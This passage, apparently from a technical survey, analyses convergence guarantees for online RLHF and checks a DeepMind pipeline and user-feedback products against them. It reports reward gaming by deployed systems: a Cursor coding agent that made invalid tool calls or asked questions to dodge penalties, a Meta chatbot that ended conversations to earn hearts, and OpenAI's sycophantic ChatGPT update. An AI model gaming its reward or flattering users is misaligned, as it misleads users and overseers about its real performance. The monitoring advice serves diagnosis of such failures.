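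Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, reach ε^(−2) without a penalty. If J includes an entropy bonus of weight β, the best unrestricted policy has a closed form: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is its expected future reward including the bonus. For a single step, differentiating the logarithm gives

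∇_θ log π(a) = [∇_θ r(a) − E_π ∇_θ r]/β.

In problems with several steps, discounted sums of future reward gradients replace the single gradients. The algorithm can learn these sums the way it learns future rewards, by treating each component of the reward gradient as a reward. If the policy network cannot represent the closed-form policy, more samples do not remove the resulting error.

### Entropy and KL regularisation

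These derivations require an optimal policy that changes smoothly with the reward. Without regularisation, the policy jumps from one response to the other where their rewards are tied. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty prevents this, and the two are equivalent up to a constant when the reference policy is uniform and every trajectory has the same length.

Regularisation also makes the inner optimum easier to reach. Zeng and colleagues assume a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition whose constant is proportional to β, so the problem becomes harder to solve as β shrinks, but it also gets closer to the unregularised problem. They therefore let β decay during training. Several policies can be optimal for the unregularised reward, but they prove that the regularised optimum converges, as β approaches zero, to the one with the highest entropy, averaged over the states that the policy visits. They use this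 policy to define Φ.

Their algorithm runs in a single loop and decreases five quantities as the number of updates k grows. The step sizes for the value estimates and the policy shrink like k^(−1/2), the reward model's step size like k^(−9/10), the penalty weight w like k^(−3/20), and β like k^(−1/20). After a million updates, β has only halved and w has fallen by a factor of 8. With these schedules, the smallest expected squared gradient so far falls like k^(−1/10), up to logarithmic factors. If β stays fixed, faster schedules for the reward model and w improve the rate to k^(−1/3), but this rate is for the regularised problem.

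### The guarantees compared

In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) study a related problem with two fixed datasets, one of comparisons and one of human-written demonstrations. They choose θ both to fit the comparisons and to make the demonstrations likely under the policy that is optimal for θ. Only the demonstrations produce a policy-response term. With a KL penalty, this term is proportional to the average reward gradient on the demonstrations minus the average on the policy's own responses. If the demonstrations get zero weight, the problem splits into the reward-modelling and policy-training stages of ordinary RLHF.

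Joint training weights demonstrations and comparisons by how many there are of each, unlike supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. Suppose 800 of 1,000 demonstrations give response A and 200 give B, but A wins only 3 of 10 comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF multiplies A's odds of 4 from the demonstrations by its odds of 3/7 from the comparisons, so the policy gives A 63% of the time. In the analysis of Li and colleagues, joint training pools the counts, so the policy gives A (800 + 3)/(1,000 + 10) = 79.5% of the time. The pooled estimate is better if demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same preferences, but pooling could hide a real disagreement between them.

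The table compares the complexity of reducing the squared gradient to ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. PARL's rate is the one Saxena and colleagues report.

| Method | Treatment of the policy's response | Cost | Increase for a tenfold smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Inverse Hessian | ε^(−1) outer updates | 10 times |
| Li and colleagues | Closed form, for demonstrations only | ε^(−2) rounds of training | 100 times |
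| Zeng and colleagues, β decaying to zero | Penalty | ε^(−10) samples | 10 billion times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed β | Penalty | ε^(−3) samples | 1,000 times |
| Saxena and colleagues | Closed form | ε^(−2) samples, plus a fixed approximation error | 100 times |
| Gaur and colleagues | Penalty with shared trajectories | ε^(−2) samples | 100 times |

The algorithms cannot be ranked by these rates, because the gradients belong to different objectives. Only the ε^(−10) result concerns the unregularised problem. Zeng and colleagues give a bound for the best iterate of the run, which a developer could identify only by measuring the gradient. Gaur and colleagues give one for an iterate drawn at random. They also cite a lower bound of ε^(−2) for a related class of bilevel problems, but it does not prove that their own rate is the best possible.

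The assumptions about the policy are restrictive. Zeng and colleagues consider finite sets of states and actions, and define the policy by applying a softmax to a table of scores. They also assume that the Hessian of J is invertible at every policy. This cannot hold as stated for such tables, because adding a constant to all the scores at one state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian is zero in that direction. Fixing one score per state would remove this redundancy at the regularised optimum, where the gradient formula uses the inverse Hessian, but the theorem would need restating.

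Saxena and colleagues allow continuous states and actions. Their inner problem may have several optima if the one the algorithm follows is locally isolated, but they assume that it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Gaur and colleagues prove that a smooth, bounded, non-constant loss cannot satisfy this condition on the whole parameter space. Along a path of steepest ascent, the condition would make the excess loss grow exponentially, which contradicts the bound. The assumption can therefore hold only on a restricted set of policy parameters.

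Gaur and colleagues instead derive the curvature they need near the reference policy. Their proof covers continuous states, finitely many actions and a multilayer policy network whose weights all depend on a fixed, limited number of trainable coordinates. At the start, every coordinate must affect the action probabilities. The value network's fixed features must be able to represent the true values. If β is also large enough, the policy stays with high probability in the region where this curvature holds.

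In the paper's worked example, which has two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, "large enough" means a β of at least 128, found by inserting the example's derivatives into the proof's sufficient condition. At that value, the optimal policy chooses neither action with a probability above 50.2%, compared with 50% under the reference policy. The experiments on this example used β = 2, which allows probabilities up to 62%.

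### Experiments with simulated feedback

Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent learns to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The outer variable sets the goal's position. The outer objective penalises distance from the centre and rewards policies that tend to move down and right, so the best position depends on how the agent responds. The single-loop algorithm with decaying β outperformed a nested-loop version and two versions with fixed β. A large fixed β prevented progress towards the true optimum, and a smaller one still did worse than decay. The grid is small enough to compute Φ exactly, so the experiment tests the objective directly, but it does not test learning from people.

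Their language experiment trained a small model to write positive tweets. The reward model and the policy were both four-layer transformers. A rule-based sentiment analyser scored each text from −1 to 1, and the text with the higher score won the comparison. The full algorithm produced more positive text than the baselines. Ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained once on text from the initial policy, did substantially worse, but it lacked fresh comparisons as well as the response term. A better control alternated reward and policy updates on fresh pairs and left out only the response term. It also produced less positive text than the full algorithm. The experiment set β to zero and used neural networks, so neither convergence theorem applies to it.

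Gaur and colleagues checked their rate on the two-action example, with ten runs from each of two starting points of the value network. For both starting points, an eightfold increase in interactions reduced the average squared gradient by a factor of about 2.86, close to the predicted √8 = 2.83. They also trained a simulated walking robot on 500 synthetic preference labels per run, generated from the true task reward without random errors. Over five runs, the average return was higher than with an adapted version of the 2025 penalty method.

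Li and colleagues tested joint training on language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, which used 61,100 comparisons and 208,000 demonstrations, joint training outperformed RLHF on a suite of six benchmarks. This result does not isolate the effect of the policy-response term, because the joint method also trains the reward model on more data.

### Which dependence in the feedback the proofs cover

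Gaur and colleagues explicitly assume that, given the trajectories raters see, the label follows a fixed distribution that depends on neither the reward model nor the policy. The policy may still determine which trajectories raters see. The label distribution need not be Bradley–Terry, so the theorem also covers raters whose length bias stays constant.

| Work | Comparisons in the outer loss | Label, given the pair |
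|---|---|---|
| PARL | From the policy that is optimal for θ | A human choice, with no separate effect of the model |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed dataset | Fixed with the dataset |
| Zeng and colleagues, theorems | Independent draws from a fixed distribution | Fixed with that distribution |
| Zeng and colleagues, tweet experiment | From the current policy | Fixed rule |
| Saxena and colleagues | From the policy that is optimal for θ | No term for a response to the model |
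| Gaur and colleagues | From the policy that is optimal for θ | Any fixed law |

The entry for PARL uses Zeng and colleagues' version of its objective. Saxena and colleagues make the assumption implicitly when they derive their gradient, because they differentiate the probabilities of the trajectories but not those of the labels. Their method also allows preference models other than Bradley–Terry.

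The theorems of Zeng and colleagues cover less than their tweet experiment suggests. Their outer gradient uses independent samples from a fixed distribution, so comparisons from the current policy would need reweighting, which can involve very large weights. The algorithm collects data for the inner problem along trajectories of the changing policy, but the appendix proves versions of both theorems that assume independent samples.

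If raters respond to the model, the label probabilities also depend on θ and the gradient gains a third term,

E[ℓ(θ; ξ, y) ∇_θ log P(y | ξ, θ)].

None of these algorithms estimates this term. In the earlier example of raters who partly follow the model and choose A with probability σ(1 + 0.5u), the term is −0.105 per comparison of A with B at the stable gap of 2. Including it would increase the gap. A developer could estimate the term only by measuring how raters respond to different models.

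The proofs also do not cover carry-over between labels. Gaur and colleagues require fresh pairs and labels at every update, and Saxena and colleagues use a sampling error of 1/B for a batch of B comparisons, which is the rate for independent draws. Li and colleagues avoid the problem during optimisation by sampling at random from a stored dataset. Correlated labels then make the dataset less representative of the population but do not affect convergence to a stationary point for that dataset.

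### Stationary points and the right reward

All these theorems bound the gradient of Φ. A point with a small gradient may be a saddle point or a poor local minimum, and even the global minimum can be wrong. The part of the loss that comes from raters' unpredictability is constant only for a fixed mix of pairs. Here the policy determines which pairs occur, so training can lower the loss by generating pairs on which raters are more predictable, while making the reward somewhat less accurate.

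Gaur and colleagues prove that this happens in their two-action example. The true reward is 0.5 times the product of the action and the state, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward model can represent this reward. With β = 2, Φ still has its minimum at a coefficient of about 0.494. The resulting policy earns slightly less true reward than the policy for the correct coefficient. The error is small because the policy responds weakly to the reward, and it shrinks further as β grows.

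A smaller β can make the error severe. In the single-prompt example, the true gap is 2, but the minimum is at a gap of 1.08 for β = 1 and 0.15 for β = 0.1. With a larger gap, the policy would give A almost every time, leaving few mixed pairs to predict.

With β = 0.02, a reward model can be almost stationary and still rank the responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is better, but the model starts with B ahead by 0.5. The policy then gives B nearly every time, so raters nearly always compare B with itself, and the gradient of Φ is below 10^(−9). The remaining gradient points the wrong way, because the model predicts comparisons of A with B worse than chance and can avoid them by making them even rarer. If the developer added a few of these comparisons regardless of the policy, they would reveal the mistake.

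## Checking a working RLHF pipeline against the theorems

Online systems for large language models usually alternate small reward updates with small policy updates and leave out the policy-response term. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Google DeepMind, which trains a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, and a simulated rater chooses between two of them. After every 64 choices, the system updates the reward model once and the policy twice.

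### The two updates

The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with a small network in place of its output layer. The reward update adds up the Bradley–Terry gradients of the 64 comparisons and clips the sum, shortening it if its length exceeds a limit. It then passes the result to AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each parameter and shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

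For two responses a and a′, the policy moves in the direction

(P(a preferred to a′) − 1/2 + ε) ∇log π(a) − β ∇KL(π_anchor ‖ π).

P is the reward model's prediction, and the anchor is a running average of the policy's recent parameters. Each pair enters the update in both orders, so the update favours the response with the higher reward and disfavours the other. The pairs include the one the rater judged and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. The second policy update uses 64 new prompts and needs no new labels, because the reward model scores the responses.

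The small constant ε is the "affirmative nudge". Earlier online algorithms lacked it, and they improved for several batches and then collapsed. Developers could keep a checkpoint from before the collapse or lower the learning rate, but both gave worse results than the nudge. If P = 0.9, setting ε = 0.05 changes the weights on the two responses from 0.4 and −0.4 to 0.45 and −0.35.

Asghari and colleagues do not prove why the nudge works, but it may counteract a side effect of the updates. Lowering the probability of a common response can raise the probability of responses that nobody has compared. Suppose a policy gives A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10%. An update that raises A's log-score by 1 and lowers B's by 1 also raises C's probability to 15%. The system samples only from the five most likely tokens at each position, so for randomly chosen samples the nudge shifts probability on average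 from all other tokens to those five. If the system sampled from the full policy, the average effect would be zero.

### Choosing informative comparisons

The reward model estimates its uncertainty using 100 additional small networks, each with a fixed random part and a trainable part. All of them are trained on the same labels. The trainable parts learn to cancel the random ones where labels are plentiful, so the networks' predictions differ mainly where labels are scarce. For each prompt, the system requests feedback on the pair of responses whose predicted choice probability varies most between the networks. On a sentiment question, this rule picked "positive" and "Neutral" instead of two wordings of "positive".

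The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, had said that such uncertainty estimates generally require too much computation for large language models. They also prove that a common method requiring less computation, which adds a bonus to the reward loss, can leave the policy unchanged under a KL penalty. The learner can increase this bonus by adding the same constant to all rewards, which changes neither the predictions nor the policy. Measuring rewards relative to a fixed policy, as VPO does, prevents the learner from increasing the bonus this way.

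The theorems for fresh labels allow the DeepMind rule, because it chooses the pair before the rater answers. They also require minimum coverage, which the rule cannot guarantee. If all sixteen responses are nearly the same, even the most informative pair provides little information.

### Results and the thousandfold projection

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system performed as well as offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Performance was the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the simulated rater would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's.

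The paper also projects that one million labels would be worth a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times that number. Both fitted curves have the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are fitted constants. This formula forces both win rates towards 100%. If the online method levelled off at a lower win rate, the gain at a million labels could be much smaller.

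The simulated rater is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It assigns each response a reward, converts the difference into a Bradley–Terry probability, and samples the choice using that probability. Fatigue, earlier questions, and shifting standards don't affect its choices, so the experiment does not test how the system handles correlated human raters. The same simulator supplies the training labels and the evaluation, so exploiting one of its quirks would raise the win rate.

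### Condition by condition

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unique limit | Unmet | Neural reward models have many solutions |
| Bounded parameters | Unknown | Depends on the strength of AdamW's shrinkage |
| Step sizes | Unknown | The paper gives no schedule |
| Separation of speeds | Unknown | The paper gives no ratio between the learning rates |
| Mixing | Met in simulation, unknown with people | The simulator has no memory |
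| Low sensitivity | Unmet | The theorem needs a strongly convex loss |

Swapping two hidden units of a neural reward model, along with their weights, gives the same rewards, so each minimum has many copies. These copies are harmless, but a non-convex loss can also have stationary points that give different rewards. The reward model is also much smaller than the simulator and may not fit the simulator's choices exactly, in which case the best fit depends on which pairs the policy produces.

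A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy limits how far the policy can move, but the anchor here follows the policy. When both stop moving, they are equal and the gradient of the penalty is zero, so the penalty slows the policy without determining where it stops. If one response keeps a higher reward, the policy can move towards giving it every time, and the pairs become less informative. Results that use a fixed reference policy to guarantee coverage therefore do not apply.

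AdamW can keep the parameters bounded however the raters behave, because its weight decay shrinks each parameter at every step. With the common averaging constants, 0.9 and 0.999, no parameter moves by more than about 7.3 times the learning rate in one step, apart from this shrinkage. If the weight decay is 0.01, a parameter that starts near zero can never exceed about 7.3/0.01 = 730 in size. Without weight decay there is no such limit. The limit proves stability, but it is so large that it barely constrains the rewards.

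For fixed parameters, the simulated comparisons are independent, so the data mix in a single step. With human raters, mixing would depend on how the developer assigns them and how long their moods last. Independence at fixed parameters does not ensure low sensitivity, because the policy changes the pairs even when the simulator's standards stay fixed. The system may still be stable, but Li and Wai's theorem cannot establish this for a neural loss.

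### Adam changes the destination

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. According to *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024), Adam's long-run path follows an "Adam vector field" that differs from the gradient of the loss. With random data, Adam typically converges to a zero of this field instead of a stationary point of the loss. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) proves convergence to a stationary point when there is no randomness, but repeats that this typically fails for certain random problems.

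An extreme case shows why. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time, and Adam uses only the current gradient. Dividing each gradient by its own size leaves only its sign, so every label moves the reward gap by the same amount, up 70% of the time and down 30%. The gap grows without bound, although the best-fitting gap is 0.847. With batches of 64 labels, the same rule settles at a predicted probability of about 0.703 that raters choose A.

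At the usual setting of 0.999 and one label per step, the error nearly disappears. The predicted probability settles at about 0.7002 for a feature that matters in every comparison. For a feature that appears in only 1% of comparisons, it settles at about 0.72, because each rare gradient makes up a larger share of the average that scales it. The error therefore depends on the feature and the batch size. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) shows that the Adam vector field has zeros if the batches are large enough.

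*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) finds that Adam in general reaches only a neighbourhood of the stationary points, even with shrinking steps, and that it diverges for some averaging constants. It also cites a 2018 counterexample showing that, for any fixed constants in a wide range, Adam can fail on some problem. A developer therefore can't prove once that the usual settings work for all reward models. Clipping can also change where training converges, because it shortens unusually large gradients and so changes their average.

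### Minibatches and a finite budget

The average of 64 independent labels has 1/64 the variance of a single label. If one rater supplies all 64 and any two labels have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times as large, so the batch is worth about 15 independent labels.

Batching also reduces the correlation between successive updates. For the rater whose moods last 20 labels on average, moods at successive labels have a correlation of 0.9, but the average moods of successive batches have a correlation of only about 0.09. The long-run variance per label stays the same, so batching doesn't make the rater's labels more informative.

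Conditions on the infinite sum of the step sizes do not apply directly to a finite run. With batches of 64, 20,000 labels allow only about 313 reward updates, and the parameters stay finite under any schedule a computer can carry out. A finite run should be judged by how far the model is from a good solution when the run ends. Even the linear one-pass bound requires about 3 billion comparisons to guarantee a squared parameter error below 1 with 4,096 features, and no comparable bound covers this neural system. Its win rate is direct evidence that it performs well under the simulator, but does not show whether the reward model has converged.

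### Theorems for neural online RLHF

Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, prove a stronger kind of result for nonlinear rewards. They use a penalty method for the bilevel problem and bound the distance of the last iterate's objective from the global optimum. Reducing the squared shortfall to ε takes on the order of ε^(−7/2) samples, so halving the shortfall takes 128 times as many. The step sizes are proportional to 1/t. The main assumptions are these:

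- Weak gradient domination: √μ (Φ* − Φ(θ)) ≤ ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ for some μ > 0, where Φ* is the best value of the objective.
- Smoothness: the gradients of the objective, the reward and the log-probabilities of the policy do not change abruptly.
- Realisability: the model class contains the reward that maximises the objective.
- Fisher non-degeneracy: every direction of change in the policy's parameters changes the log-probabilities of its actions by a minimum average amount.

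The first assumption makes every stationary point a global optimum, which removes the main difficulty of non-convex training. Like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, it cannot hold over an unbounded parameter space, because the objective is bounded. Fisher non-degeneracy can also fail, because adding the same constant to every softmax score leaves the policy unchanged, and because the log-probabilities become less sensitive to the parameters as the policy concentrates on one action.

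The global optimum of this objective may not be the right reward either. Gaur and colleagues average the predicted probability of the rater's choice instead of its logarithm. If raters choose A 70% of the time and the model predicts A with probability q, the average is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. For a single pair, the optimum therefore exaggerates the preference as far as the limits on the rewards allow.

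The bound also has terms for the error of the neural network that estimates future rewards. One is proportional to D⁷/m^(1/6) for a network with D layers of m neurons. Ignoring constants, a network with two layers would need more than 4 trillion neurons per layer to bring this term below 1.

Other recent results use simpler policies. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses SAIL, a method that replaces the bilevel problem with a single policy update. Its main analysis assumes a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features plus a normalising constant. For general differentiable policies and the original SAIL objective, the paper guarantees only that the gradient becomes small.

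*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) considers labels that may deviate from the assumed preferences. It assumes a log-linear policy, a finite set of responses, and bounded parameters. The paper states that its convergence analysis does not directly cover transformers that generate text token by token, because their features change with the parameters.

A regret bound does not require recovering the parameters. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that the total regret of a greedy online method can stay below a constant however long the method runs. Its conditions imply that the rewards are bounded and that a policy's regret is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount. The second property is hard to verify for open-ended text, where many responses are almost equally good. The guarantee also relies on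 a fixed reference policy, whereas the DeepMind system uses a moving anchor.

### Keeping data and restarting policies

If a developer retrains in separate rounds, the result depends on what carries over from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds with simulated labels. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better responses, and a much smaller reward model learned from those choices. The policy had 410 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps with PPO. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

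| What the next round inherits | Options | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample | Keeping all data worked best |
| Reward models | Latest model, ensemble, or average of the parameters | Little difference for small reward models |
| Policy | Latest policy, a point between old and new parameters, or the original supervised model | Restarting from the supervised model was most reliable |

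In the first round, the policy's score under the large reward model collapsed once the policy moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, all methods of combining data avoided this collapse when the policy restarted from the supervised model. Keeping all the data gave the best scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the latest data alone. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from having more comparisons, not just from mixing old and new ones.

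Combining reward models helped more when they had 160 million parameters than when they had 70 million. At the larger size, using an ensemble, or taking the lowest score from any of its members, worked almost as well as keeping all the data. Progress slowed after about three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

Policies that continued from their latest parameters often could not recover from earlier overoptimisation. Their responses had become less varied, so later rounds had less variety to learn from. Starting from a point between the old and new parameters improved results steadily on average but did not fix the worst runs.

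The DeepMind experiments included a similar baseline, which retrained from the original models on all the data after every 400 batches. It did much better than offline training. But the best DeepMind algorithm never restarts the policy, the choice that worked worst for Wolf and colleagues. These results need not conflict. Wolf and colleagues waited 6,000 policy steps before collecting new comparisons, whereas the DeepMind system collects them after every two, which gives the policy much less time to exploit an error.

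### Products that learn from users

Some coding tools update almost continuously from what users do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If users accept with probability p, the expected reward of a suggestion is

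0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. Deploying a new version and collecting the next set of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

This method needs no reward model, but the policy gradient is unbiased only for data from the current version of the model, which is why Cursor deploys so often. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making only easy suggestions, so a developer must also check how many useful suggestions it leaves out.

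Cursor later applied the approach to its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new versions as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. The team also reports two failures caused by how the system turned user interactions into rewards.

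The pipeline originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool such as a file reader. The agent could therefore avoid a negative reward on a hard task by making an invalid call, and training reinforced this behaviour. The missing labels depended on what the agent did, as in the earlier examples of selective labels. Counting invalid calls as failures fixed the problem. In the other case, the agent could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of editing. Its rate of edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

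User reactions can be misleading even when the system records them correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained for hearts. The researchers then trained two new policies with the prediction as part of the reward.

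| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The policy with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. This was a single round of training, not a continuous loop. It still shows how a reward model that predicts well across existing policies can fail once a new policy optimises its predictions.

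The smaller gain is also less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the test treats all prompts as independent. With ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.02 between the same user's reactions, the design effect would be 1.18, which would raise the p-value to just above 0.05. The 28% gain would remain significant even with a design effect of 8.

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks they probably amplified the shift, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

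The offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because both relied partly on the same kind of user approval.

### Warning signs in the log

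A developer can look for signs that a condition has failed without knowing the true reward.

| Sign | What to record | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scale keeps growing | Reward gaps on a fixed set of pairs | No finite limit, or an optimiser that overshoots |
| Residuals follow the model version | Repeated old pairs, scored by a frozen reward model | Raters respond to the model |
| Reward rises while fresh human preference falls | New human comparisons with a fixed older policy | Reward hacking or biased labels |
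| The result depends on rater order | Models trained on reordered copies of the log | Slow mixing or several limits |
| Fewer outputs get a usable label | Missing labels for each model version | The policy influences which outputs get labels |

Reward gaps normally grow early in training, but the growth is suspicious if predicted agreement exceeds the agreement measured on new labels. An example is a typical gap of 3, which predicts 95% agreement, when new raters agree only 85% of the time. In the DeepMind policy update, a growing scale also makes good responses harder to tell apart. Without the nudge, a gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.45, and a gap of 6 gives only 0.498.

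If the residuals on repeated old pairs change with the model version, the randomised comparison of raters accustomed to different versions can show whether the model caused the change.

Fresh human comparisons should come from people who do not supply the training labels and who, preferably, follow different instructions. With 1,000 comparisons per version, a fall in the win rate from 60% to 55% is about 2.3 standard errors. If the reward model's score rises over the same period, the developer has reason to stop optimising against it. Comparisons by the same kind of user who supplies the reward could miss the problem, as they did at OpenAI.

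To test whether rater order affects the reward model, the developer can retrain it several times on the same log, changing the order of the raters but keeping each rater's labels together. Retraining in the original order with different random seeds shows how much the rewards vary by chance. If reordering the raters changes the rewards on a fixed set of pairs by much more than this, either the latest raters have too much influence or the updates have reached different solutions. The test covers only part of the feedback loop because the log is fixed, whereas a different rater order would also have changed which questions the system asked.

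Some changes are too gradual for any of these measures to detect. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often over several generations, without a sudden change in a test score or training metric. OpenAI attributes this to training incentives. Counting unusual words and phrases in a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, and comparing the counts with those of a much older version, could reveal such a trend sooner.
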